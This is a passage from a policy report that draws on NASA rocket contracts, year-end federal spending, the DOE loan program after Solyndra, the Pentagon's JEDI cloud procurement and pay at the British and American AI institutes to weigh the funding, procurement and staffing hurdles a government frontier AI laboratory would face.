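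NASA gave up on both upgrades in February 2026. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examined them along with two other systems that the agency planned to cancel or repurpose. Together, the four contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. The auditors projected that all four systems would have fallen further behind schedule if work had continued.

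NASA still plans to use the basic rocket and now intends to fly a standardized version more often, with a test mission in low Earth orbit before it tries to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. It has not chosen between SpaceX and Blue Origin landers to take them to the surface, CBS News reported in *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). The Orion capsule is also over budget, and accounts for almost 75 percent of the cumulative cost overruns on NASA's current major projects, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

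Reliable funding thus helped the rocket avoid cancellation but did not speed up its development. Congress had tied the money to a particular design and set of suppliers, so NASA had little freedom to change course when cheaper rockets appeared. The same could happen in AI if Congress wrote a site, a chip supplier or a technical method into law. AI methods change much faster than rocket engines, so such a commitment would probably do more harm.

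### Falcon 9 and the fixed price

Most contracts for the Space Launch System were cost-plus, like those of the Manhattan Project. NASA instead used a fixed-price contract to help SpaceX develop Falcon 9, a smaller rocket that carries cargo to the International Space Station. Under this kind of contract, the company receives an agreed sum and has to cover any overrun. NASA paid SpaceX fixed amounts for reaching milestones such as a design review or a test flight, and SpaceX also invested its own money.

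SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 from scratch to first launch in four and a half years for just over $300 million, according to *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used the agency's standard cost model and originally estimated that the same rocket would have cost $3.977 billion with NASA's traditional methods and $1.695 billion with a more commercial approach.

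NASA staff then visited the company, corrected the technical inputs and reran the model. The revised estimates were $1.383 billion for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one. People who cite the $4 billion figure as the cost of government development often leave out the revision.

Even the revised estimates are not fully comparable, because the fixed-price one excludes the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected problems. These items add $483 million to the cost-plus estimate, about half of the gap between the two. Much of the other half comes from NASA's assumptions. For the fixed-price case, the analysts assumed no government oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team, which lowered the model's estimate. The better evidence is that SpaceX built the rocket for roughly the fixed-price figure.

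NASA also ranked the six assumptions by weight. Oversight, which can make officials cautious as well as add paperwork, ranked first, unstable requirements second and yearly funding last. These weights come from only one cost model, but they suggest that more secure funding would have removed a fairly small part of the difference.

Fixed prices have also worked for the new lunar landers. A March 2026 audit found that SpaceX's lander contract had grown by only 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, New Space Economy reports. But yearly budgets affected the program. NASA received $2.5 billion less than it had requested for landers in fiscal 2021, and it initially chose one company, although it had wanted at least two so that they would compete.

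Fixed prices work badly when the buyer does not yet know what it wants. In 2021 NASA agreed on a fixed price with Northrop Grumman for the living quarters of a planned space station near the Moon. The combined contract value was $1.3 billion, and NASA itself estimated a less than 1 percent chance of meeting the launch date. In 2024 NASA switched to a cost-plus contract, saying a fixed price was difficult to administer for a development project, and the value rose to $1.8 billion.

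Frontier AI shares some features with both cases. A government could pay a company for a model that passed agreed tests, but researchers often don't know which abilities matter until they have built the model. Milestone payments also leave the technical decisions to the company, so the project would not be government-run.

### Spending the money before it expires

Yearly budgets affect what agencies buy as well as how long projects take. Many appropriations expire on September 30, and an agency loses whatever it has not committed by then. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explain the consequences with a simple model. An agency has a budget *B* to divide between two halves of a year, and it learns how valuable spending is in each half only when that half arrives. In the first half it observes α₁ and chooses its spending to maximize

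α₁*v*(*x*₁) + E[α₂*v*(*x*₂)], where *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *B*.

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts spent, α₁ and α₂ measure how much the agency needs to spend in each half, and E is the expected value. The function *v* rises more slowly as spending grows, because the agency funds the best projects first. The agency holds money back in case of an emergency in the second half. If none comes, it spends the remainder on whatever is available, since unspent money is worth nothing to it.

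The model predicts a rush of poor spending at the end of the year, and the two economists found one. They studied 14.6 million federal contracts worth $2.6 trillion from 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 8.7 percent of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, almost five times the average for other weeks. When Congress passed the budget ten weeks late, about the average delay between 2000 and 2009, the share committed in the last month of the fiscal year rose by about one percentage point.

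To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the government's ratings of 686 large computer projects worth $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating than those that began at other times. Projects in the bottom two of five rating bands made up 49 percent of last-week spending, compared with 9 percent of spending in the rest of the year. A few very large, low-rated projects account for much of this gap. When every project counts equally, the shares are about 11 and 6 percent.

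The drop in quality was about the same among projects from the same contracting office, which suggests that it wasn't caused by worse offices acting later. But the drop came entirely from the judgments of agencies' chief information officers, and the scores for cost and schedule showed no clear effect. Those scores are weak measures, because agencies could reset a project's targets after missing them.

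Since 1992 Congress has let the Department of Justice move some unspent money into a fund for computer systems and similar projects, where it remains available for years. Only 3.4 percent of the department's computer spending came in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1 percent at other agencies. There is much less evidence on quality, because only 15 of the department's projects had ratings. The only rated project from the last week had the highest rating.

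This research is closely relevant because computers would be one of a government AI laboratory's largest purchases. Managers who held back money for emergencies would start the year with fewer chips than they could afford. In September, they might buy whatever a supplier could put under contract before the fiscal year ended.

### Money that lasts longer

The obvious remedy is to let agencies keep unspent money. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that, with full rollover, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13 percent and still get the same value. In their simulations, two-year budgets achieve 70 percent of the gain from full rollover, and a four-month grace period achieves 90 percent. These figures assume that agencies do not procrastinate, so deadlines may have some value that the model does not include.

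Congress can fund programs for several years at a time. The Constitution's two-year limit on appropriations applies only to raising and supporting armies, and Congress already gives some programs money that lasts several years or never expires. But legislators have reasons to resist doing this more widely. The yearly vote is one of their main ways to control agencies, and a large sum for future years counts against the current year's budget.

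Unspent money also looks like proof that an agency asked for too much. Senator Tom Coburn criticized the Justice Department in 2008 for keeping "unneeded and unspent money" that it could have returned to taxpayers. If officials expect Congress to subtract their savings from the next budget, they will save nothing, even if they are allowed to keep the money. Liebman and Mahoney therefore think that rollover works only if Congress can credibly promise not to subtract the savings. In the model, even a 25 percent chance that Congress keeps its word gives more than half of the full benefit.

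The Energy Department's research appropriations generally remain available until the department spends them, but the Super Collider still needed new money every year, so funding without an expiry date would not have saved it. A longer commitment would have to cover future funding, as CERN's members try to do. Such a commitment might also help with staffing. Glenn Lockwood, a computing specialist who left a national laboratory for Microsoft, argues that budget swings of even 8 percent seriously harm partnerships with companies and the government's ability to keep skilled people. This is one practitioner's opinion, though it fits the Texas laboratory's trouble recruiting senior physicists.

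Congress could give an AI laboratory several years of funding at the start, but nobody knows how much the work will cost. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubled every year and Congress provided five times the first year's cost, the money would run out halfway through the third year, and the laboratory would have to ask Congress for more.

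## Oversight and caution at the Energy Department's loan office after Solyndra

Several groups of officials check how an agency spends the money Congress provides. They can catch fraud and waste but also make agency staff reluctant to take risks. The Department of Energy's loan office shows both effects. One of its first borrowers, the solar panel maker Solyndra, went bankrupt in September 2011. The office then made no new loans for more than two years, although it had about $51 billion left to lend.

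### Who watches a federal program

An agency's inspector general chooses what to audit, has agents who investigate suspected crimes, and sends reports to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. Inspectors general have limited independence because a president can dismiss them, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

GAO audits programs when a law requires it or a congressional committee asks. It publishes recommendations and tracks whether agencies adopt them, but it cannot force agencies to comply. Congressional committees have more power to punish, because they can subpoena documents, question officials in public and propose cutting a program's budget. They also choose their own targets, and the party out of power has an interest in exposing an administration's failures.

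A troubled program can face several reviews at once. Government Executive (2012) reported that in January 2012 the inspector general, Congress and a White House panel were all reviewing the Energy Department's loan program. Contracts attract similar scrutiny. For example, the Defense Department's inspector general investigated the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract.

Officials have good reason to fear a visible loss more than a missed opportunity, because a failed loan has a known dollar amount and can be traced to the borrower and the official who approved it. If the office turns down a company that would have succeeded, the company may never build its factory, and nobody can prove what would have happened.

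A project that brings a gain *B* if it works and a loss *C* if it fails is worth funding when its chance of success is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 10 percent. But the official who decides may weigh blame against credit instead. If the blame for a failure is three times as strong as the credit for a success, the same formula gives a threshold of 75 percent. The official would then reject every project with a chance of success between 10 and 75 percent, and an auditor would find no losses from those rejections.

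### The $535 million guarantee

Congress created the loan guarantee program in 2005 for new energy technologies that private lenders considered too risky. The government promises to repay the lender if the borrower defaults. The 2009 economic stimulus law added a temporary version, called Section 1705, with its own money to cover expected losses. Solyndra was the first company to receive a Section 1705 guarantee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loan Guarantees for Clean Energy Technologies*. The Energy Department approved the guarantee in September 2009 for a factory in Fremont, California. The lender, a Treasury Department bank, was also part of the government.

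The Treasury Office of Inspector General later concluded that the department's consultation with the Treasury on the Solyndra loan was rushed. KQED, a California broadcaster, quoted the line "the train has really left the station on this deal" from an internal email. About a week before the loan closed, a loan office employee warned two senior officials about a department forecast that rooftop solar systems would cost $2.50 per watt in 2015. The figure for Solyndra's product was $3.19, according to Power Magazine.

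Solar prices did fall, and Solyndra ended up selling its panels for much less than they cost to make. It laid off 1,100 workers and filed for bankruptcy on September 6, 2011. Two days later, agents from the FBI and the department's inspector general raided the company, the Center for Public Integrity reports. Republican congressmen Cliff Stearns and Fred Upton led a congressional investigation.

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General spent four years investigating the Solyndra loan guarantee. *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) put the loss at more than $500 million and blamed it mainly on the company, which had given the department inaccurate and misleading information. It also found that department staff had missed several chances to notice this. Employees told the investigators they had felt "tremendous pressure" to process applications.

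Better checks might therefore have prevented the loss. Between 2007 and 2010, GAO made 15 recommendations to the program, largely because the department kept moving ahead before it had basic controls. Oversight after the event was much less useful for guiding lending, since the inspector general didn't report conclusions until almost six years after the guarantee.

### The loss and the rest of the portfolio

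Congress had expected some borrowers to fail. The department set aside about $4.6 billion to cover the expected cost of its loans, including defaults. By November 2014 five borrowers had defaulted, at an estimated cost of $807 million, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015). That cost was 3.7 percent of the money paid out and less than a fifth of the reserve, and Solyndra accounted for well over half of it. The department had promised the five borrowers about $1.53 billion but had paid out less than 60 percent of that when they defaulted.

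The carmaker Tesla had borrowed about $465 million from a related program for fuel-efficient vehicles. It repaid the loan in May 2013, years early, with money from a stock sale. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Early Loan Repayment Gets Props From Energy Dept* (2013) describes how the new energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, used the repayment to answer the program's critics. But a lender can earn only interest on a loan it could lose entirely. The government received no share of Tesla's later growth, so even its best-known success could not offset the loss on Solyndra.

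GAO reported that the loan portfolio was expected to have a net cost of $2.21 billion over the life of the loans, including the defaults. Some press reports said it would earn $5 billion, but that figure was expected interest before subtracting what the department paid to borrow the money.

The loss rate has since fallen. *DOE EDF*, a Department of Energy slide presentation, lists losses of $1.03 billion as of February 2026, or 2.0 percent of the money paid out. The department had reported almost the same losses, $1.02 billion, in September 2020, when it had paid out much less. The rate fell mostly because the office lent more, and many of the newer borrowers have had little time to default.

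### Why the lending stopped

The table shows new lending under the guarantee and vehicle programs. The figures through 2014 come from GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2014), and those for the Biden administration come from McCarthy and St. John's *Here's every Biden-era energy loan*.

| Period | New loans and guarantees | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to September 2011 | 36 | $24.1 billion |
| October 2011 to December 2013 | 0 | $0 |
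| 2014 | 2 | $6.2 billion |
| January 2021 to January 2025 | 53 | Over $107 billion |

Lending stayed low for the rest of the decade. The total the office had issued since 2009 rose by only about $5.4 billion between May 2014 and September 2020.

The timing alone does not show that Solyndra caused the slowdown in lending. Section 1705, the legal authority for 31 of the 36 early deals, expired on September 30, 2011, and the office was still closing deals that month, when Solyndra went bankrupt. The vehicle program had made its last loan in March, six months before the bankruptcy.

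The office was left mostly with the original 2005 program, which had never guaranteed a loan. Borrowers under that program generally had to pay a fee to cover the government's expected losses. At the 20 percent rate the department assumed for renewable projects, a company borrowing $500 million would owe $100 million, and it would not learn the exact fee until the end of the process. Other applicants were not ready. Four nuclear projects seeking a combined $43.6 billion still lacked licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

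Interviews in GAO's *Department of Energy* (2013) also provide some direct evidence of caution. Some of the nine applicants for loan guarantees said the Solyndra default and other problems had made the department more careful about closing deals. Most of the five vehicle companies said the publicity had hurt the vehicle loan program too. In April 2011 Congress had given the office $170 million to help renewable and efficiency projects with their fees. Nearly two years later the office had used none of it, and none of the nine applications then under detailed review was close to approval. This money had no expiry date, so the end of Section 1705 cannot explain the delay.

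Expired lending authority probably explains most of the fall in the number of deals. Solyndra probably slowed the rest, though fourteen interviews cannot show by how much. Barack Obama was in office throughout the pause, so a change of president does not explain it.

Later, changes of administration mattered more. In January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans* (2026) announced that the office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, was restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion in loans and commitments. The department also said that about $85 billion of the office's Biden-era lending came after the 2024 election. If so, the office did most of that lending in the last weeks before a hostile administration took over, much as agencies rush to spend expiring budgets in September.

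By 2025 auditors were criticizing the office for lending too little. Congress had given one of its programs $250 billion of lending authority in 2022, and two years later the office had used it for one loan, of about $1.4 billion. The office had grown from 104 staff to 412, so understaffing is not an obvious explanation. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2025) suggested that Congress consider reducing the authority. Auditors can thus notice missed opportunities, but they criticize a program as a whole, whereas the officials who approved Solyndra had to explain one decision.

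The office may have stayed cautious. In *Energy Dominance Financing Isn't Truly Dominant. But It Should Be*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Lane and Dellatolas (2026) call it slow and "overly cautious in project selection". Its largest deal, worth nearly $27 billion, went to two established electric utilities. The office had $189 billion of requests waiting at the end of fiscal 2025. Lane and Dellatolas also blame staff shortages and a convoluted approval process, so fear of another Solyndra is at most part of the reason.

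### Research on audits and discretion

Economists have measured the effects of oversight more precisely in other countries. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, combining engineers' assessments with a survey of how the responsible civil service organizations managed their staff. Completion rates were 18 percent higher in organizations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and 14 percent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring.

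This was not an experiment, and some organizations may have tightened their monitoring because their projects were already in trouble. The monitoring score also includes rewards for performance, so it measures more than audits.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with about 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought routine goods for government offices. Some officers, chosen at random, got cash to spend without prior approval from government accountants, who also could no longer demand extra documents from them. These officers paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the accountant tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay lowered prices only where the accountant did not cause such delays.

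The experiment is strong evidence that an approval step can cost more than it saves. However, it covered goods such as office paper, whose prices auditors can easily compare across offices. A government AI laboratory would place a few very large orders for chips, with fewer prices to compare and much more money for a dishonest official to steal.

Audits can also change officials' behavior in unintended ways. Chile's national comptroller used a risk score to choose which public bodies to audit. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared otherwise similar bodies just above and just below the cutoff. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and awarded more contracts directly to a chosen supplier. Procurement law favored auctions because they are more competitive, but auctions have more steps in which auditors can find a mistake, so officials chose the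 procedure that was safer for them.

The best evidence for audits comes from Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20 percent. Using a model, they attribute most of the reduction to fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The lottery makes this result more reliable than the Nigerian one.

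These findings are consistent. Brazil's auditors were looking for stolen money, and audits discourage theft if courts act on the results. The harm in Pakistan and Chile came from checks on procedure, which also applied to honest officials.

### Failed training runs as losses

AI researchers run many training experiments to find out which methods are worth using at full scale, and many fail. An auditor can price the chips and electricity each experiment uses, so a failed $50 million run would look much like a defaulted loan in the accounts, even if it showed researchers which method to avoid. Managers who expected to defend every failed run at a hearing would probably stick to small variations on methods that already worked.

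Officials could draw the same lesson from the loan office's own record. None of its five defaulted projects had a long-term contract to sell its output, and none of the 21 projects with such contracts had defaulted by November 2014. An official who wanted to avoid another Solyndra would therefore favor projects with a guaranteed buyer. Frontier AI research has no equivalent, because nobody knows beforehand how good a model will be.

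A government AI laboratory would have some protection from political backlash that the loan office lacked. Solyndra was a private company, and critics suspected that political pressure had helped it get its federal loan. A failed experiment inside a government laboratory does not enrich outside investors, and people expect scientists to get some negative results. The greater danger would be a single training run that cost billions and produced a model worse than those of private labs.

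Congress could set money aside for a laboratory's failed experiments and ask auditors to judge its experiments as a group. It did something similar for the loan office. Defaults there cost far less than the reserve, but Solyndra still became a national scandal. A reserve would help only if committee leaders were willing to defend it after an expensive failure. Secrecy would keep many failures out of public hearings, as it did for Leslie Groves on the Manhattan Project, but it would also make fraud harder to catch.

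## The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract and procurement law

A government AI laboratory would need computing power before it could run experiments, and procurement law would govern how it bought or rented that power. The Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy computing on a large scale was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years for cloud computing, or renting computers in a supplier's data centers. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 and cancelled it in 2021, after a court had stopped the work for more than a year.

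### The steps of a federal purchase

Most agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which combines requirements from Congress with many that officials added. A large purchase has five steps.

The agency first writes a requirement. Officials decide what they need, study what companies sell and arrange funding. This step has no deadline and can take longer than all the others. In August 2024, the Pentagon was in the early phases of planning its current cloud purchase (Albon, 2024, *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor*). It did not ask for bids until 25 months later.

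The agency then issues a solicitation, a public document that sets out what it needs, the contract terms and how officials will judge the bids. Companies usually get at least 30 days to respond to a large solicitation, though agencies can allow less time for commercial services.

Officials then evaluate the bids for quality and price, and may negotiate with the best bidders and ask for revised offers. This takes weeks for a simple purchase and often many months for a complex one. A designated official picks the winner, and the agency explains the decision to the losing bidders.

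The last step, a bid protest, happens only if a company objects. It can protest to the agency, GAO or the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, and it can challenge the terms of a solicitation before anyone has won. A prompt protest to GAO normally freezes the award or the work, and GAO has to decide within 100 days. The court has no such deadline, and a lawsuit there does not automatically freeze anything, but the judge can issue an injunction. A company that has lost at GAO can start again in court. Companies protest only a small share of federal contracts, but on a $10 billion contract with one winner, legal fees are tiny compared with what a losing bidder might gain.

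### JEDI from 2017 to 2021

In September 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the department to speed up its move to the cloud. The solicitation followed in July 2018, according to *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, from the think tank CSIS, and called for one company to serve the whole department.

Oracle, which had a much smaller cloud business than Amazon or Microsoft, protested to GAO in August 2018, before bids were due. It argued that the law favored dividing the work among several suppliers, that the minimum requirements unfairly shut it out, and that officials with ties to Amazon had influenced the plan. GAO rejected the protest in November, and Oracle sued in December. In July 2019 the judge agreed that the single-supplier plan violated a statute but ruled against Oracle because the company could not meet a valid minimum requirement.

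The Pentagon had continued to evaluate bids during these challenges and narrowed the field to Amazon and Microsoft. *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon* (Eversden, 2019) reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, warned in June 2019 that more delay would harm troops. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. The Pentagon had planned to choose a supplier in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*.

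Amazon sued in November. It alleged errors in the evaluation and said President Trump had turned the process against the company because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. The judge issued an injunction in February 2020 on the narrow ground that the Pentagon had probably misjudged whether the data storage in one part of Microsoft's offer met the requirements. The Pentagon reviewed the bids again and confirmed its choice of Microsoft in September, but the lawsuit continued.

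The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General also investigated the contract, though the inquiry did not itself stop the purchase. Its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) came out in April, ten months after the inquiry began. According to Breaking Defense, investigators interviewed more than 80 officials and concluded that choosing a single supplier was lawful, but they did not examine whether Microsoft's bid was better than Amazon's.

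In January 2021 the Pentagon warned Congress that it might give up on JEDI if the court agreed to hear Amazon's claim about Trump, because the case would take too long. The court refused to dismiss Amazon's case that spring, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract about two months later, on July 6. The Pentagon said its needs had changed. But ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative* reports that a senior official told the New York Times the dispute had lasted so long that the system would be outdated as soon as the Pentagon deployed it. Both explanations can be true, since the needs changed partly because the lawsuits took so long.

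### The replacement and its successor

The same day, the Pentagon announced the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), which would use several suppliers. In December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on the contract, which had a $9 billion ceiling (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). The four companies compete for individual orders, and none had much reason to challenge the award.

A further replacement is already late. In August 2025 officials planned to ask for bids by the end of March 2026 and choose suppliers early in the fiscal year starting in October 2026, according to MeriTalk. The solicitation came out on September 8, 2026, more than five months after the planned date, with bids due on October 6. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026), the new contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over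 up to ten years. A companion contract for smaller suppliers and other services should follow in 2027.

An AI project could rent computers through an existing contract of this kind and avoid most of the five steps. But these contracts are small by the standards of frontier AI. The Pentagon had committed about $1 billion through JWCC by September 2026, almost four years after the award. Even the successor's full ceiling would average about $2.2 billion a year for the whole department, and a leading AI lab spends several times as much on computing. A frontier project would probably need its own contract, with its own risk of protests.

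### Where the time went

The Pentagon took 63 months to get from Shanahan's order to a contract that military offices could use.

| Period | Months | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to July 2018 | 10 | Planning and writing the requirement |
| July 2018 to October 2019 | 15 | Bidding and evaluation, with Oracle's challenges |
| October 2019 to July 2021 | 21 | Amazon's lawsuit and the second review |
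| July 2021 to December 2022 | 17 | A new competition |

A protest or lawsuit was pending for about 30 of these months, 10 for Oracle and 20 for Amazon. Oracle's challenges delayed the contract by less than 10 months, because the Pentagon kept evaluating proposals while GAO and the court considered them. Amazon's lawsuit delayed it by nearly 20 months and also led to the new competition.

Litigation therefore explains about half of the delay, and perhaps more if it also caused the restart. The new competition is a better guide to how long an ordinary large purchase takes. It took 17 months even though the Pentagon already knew the market and considered only a few companies.

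Delays like these would push back the start of a state project. Suppose the project then improved its models 50 percent faster than private labs. By the formula given earlier, if buying computers took 17 months, the project would catch up 51 months after the decision to begin, and if it took 63 months, catching up would take almost 16 years. JEDI was an unusually bad case, and military offices kept renting computers through smaller contracts while they waited for it. A state AI project could also start small this way, but it could not train a frontier model until it had a very large number of chips in one place.

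### What the rules protect

Procurement rules exist partly to give companies a fair chance, which also helps the government find better and cheaper suppliers. They are also meant to keep officials honest, and JEDI gave people reason to worry about that. Federal News Network reports that the inspector general found ethical violations by two officials, though none that affected the outcome, and that the department had wrongly given Amazon some of Microsoft's confidential information after the award. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called JEDI the "poster child for a procurement gone wrong" in *IG Report Shows Just How Problematic the JEDI Contract Process Has Been*.

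The accusation against Trump was more serious. The inspector general found no evidence that White House pressure had influenced the staff who chose Microsoft. But the White House claimed a legal privilege over presidential communications, which limited the inquiry, according to Courthouse News. Amazon's lawsuit was the main remaining way to test the accusation, and no court ruled on it because the Pentagon cancelled the contract. A president who cared about an AI project might well have favorites among the cloud and chip companies, so a project exempt from bid protests would lose a safeguard against favoritism.

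The rules also guard against dependence on one supplier. Once an organization has moved its data and software into one company's cloud, leaving is expensive, and the supplier can charge more. Congress therefore made several suppliers the default for very large contracts of this type. The Pentagon wanted an exception mainly because one cloud would be simpler to secure and connect, and ordering would be faster without a small competition each time.

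The critics of this plan were largely right. The single award was meant to save time, but it gave the loser a strong reason to sue. The Pentagon dropped the single-award approach in 2021, when John Sherman, its acting chief information officer, said users now needed several clouds, as Intelligence Community News reported in *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*.

However, Sherman also said that the department's needs had been different when it designed JEDI, so one supplier might have been a reasonable choice in 2017. The CIA had hired Amazon alone for its cloud in 2013 and used it for years before adding other companies. Even with competition, Amazon has received 55 percent of JWCC's money and Microsoft 28 percent, while Oracle and Google share the remaining 17 percent.

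Training an AI model is harder to divide among suppliers. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so they usually have to sit close together on a fast network, and splitting one run among four rival clouds would be impractical. A state laboratory could still use different suppliers for different sites or successive generations of computers. This would preserve some competition and give losing bidders another chance to win a contract before they went to court.

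### Letting companies propose the technology

JEDI also ran into trouble because the Pentagon wrote a detailed requirement for a technology that was changing quickly. An alternative is to describe a broad need and let companies suggest how to meet it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches in an Air Force program that gives small companies research contracts.

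In the program's conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. Both types used the same review process. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals and funded them in order as far as the available money allowed.

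Companies that narrowly missed an award were probably much like those that narrowly won one, so Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity to look for a jump in later success at the award cutoff. They focused on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the program, and followed them until early 2023.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 16.5 percent. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards were worth about $150,000 each, compared with about $50,000 for open awards, but had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They did make firms more likely to win further awards from the same program. The Air Force considered this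 a problem because some firms lived on its small research contracts and never sold it a product.

Open competitions attracted somewhat different firms, including more from Silicon Valley, but this does not seem to explain the results. The benefits also appeared among firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Winning a conventional competition did lead to more patenting when the topic was less specific.

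The design makes this strong evidence about small awards to new suppliers. It is weaker evidence about a frontier laboratory, whose computer purchases would be thousands of times larger. The study also counted any later military contract as adoption, even one for a different technology, and did not measure how fast agencies bought things. Its lesson applies best where officials don't know what is possible, such as in new chip designs or training methods. It applies less to data centers, where officials know fairly well what they want and the hard part is getting it quickly.

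### The rewrite of the regulation

In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) back to provisions that statutes require or that are essential to sound procurement. They rewrote the whole regulation within about six months, and agencies began using the new text through temporary waivers called class deviations.

Making the changes permanent has been slower because each draft must go through public comment. Officials plan 12 rules, and the first four, issued in June 2026, covered 20 parts of the regulation, according to the law-firm alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Four more followed on September 18, with 31 days for comment, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Kevin Rhodes, the official leading the work, has stayed on in a limited role to help finish it, Federal News Network reported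 in *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

Many of the changes remove paperwork early in a purchase. For example, agencies now need a written acquisition plan only for contracts they consider high-risk, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). The draft rules also set a 35-day target for agencies to decide protests that companies file with them directly, the law firm Schwabe notes.

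The evidence of faster buying is still anecdotal. Jeff Koses, the senior procurement executive at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, gives examples in a post titled *Cutting Red Tape, Strengthening Results*. GSA bought a data analytics service in 21 days for about $2 million, 43 percent less than it had estimated. Replacing a written plan with an oral one saved about four weeks on a $60 million purchase for the Pentagon's AI office. Koses chose these cases to promote the overhaul, and the post does not compare them with similar purchases under the old rules.

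Better evidence may take time. An official working on the Defense Department's part of the rewrite told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) that it will be very difficult to link faster buying to removing a particular rule. Staff losses could also hide any gain in speed. GSA's acquisition workforce shrank by 30 percent in the year before February 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says 'community readiness' poses challenge to acquisition overhaul*.

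The overhaul would probably not have saved JEDI. The right to protest and the preference for several suppliers come from statutes, which an administration cannot override by rewriting a regulation. Congress could exempt an AI project from protests, or the project could use other transactions for some of its work. Otherwise, litigation could delay the project by more than a year, even if the overhaul shortened the paperwork by weeks.

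## Government pay and hiring at the British and American AI institutes

Once a government had bought its computers, it would need people who know how to train frontier models. Most of them work for a few companies that pay far more than any civil service. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already recruit from the same labor market. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Because they don't build frontier models, their experience is only a partial guide to staffing a government laboratory that would.

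The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak's government set up a taskforce that year and turned it into an institute in November, at a summit on AI safety. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI but kept its core mission, as the advocacy group ARI noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By October 2026 its name had changed again to include "Super Intelligence".

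| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Government money | £360 million (about $480 million) in total | About $10 million in 2026 |
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Small; $10 million would pay 40 people if each cost $250,000 |
| Top pay for technical staff | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 in salary, normally $250,600 with bonuses (2025) |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | No permanent director |

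The budgets and the British salary come from The New York Times. The British staff numbers come from *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute. The American pay limits come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute. The British budget appears to cover several years. Spread over five, it would come to $96 million a year, nearly ten times the American budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to put the American center into law, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

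The British and American institutes pay almost the same top technical salaries, so a higher pay ceiling cannot explain the British institute's larger staff. However, the same salary probably compares better with what other employers pay in London than in San Francisco.

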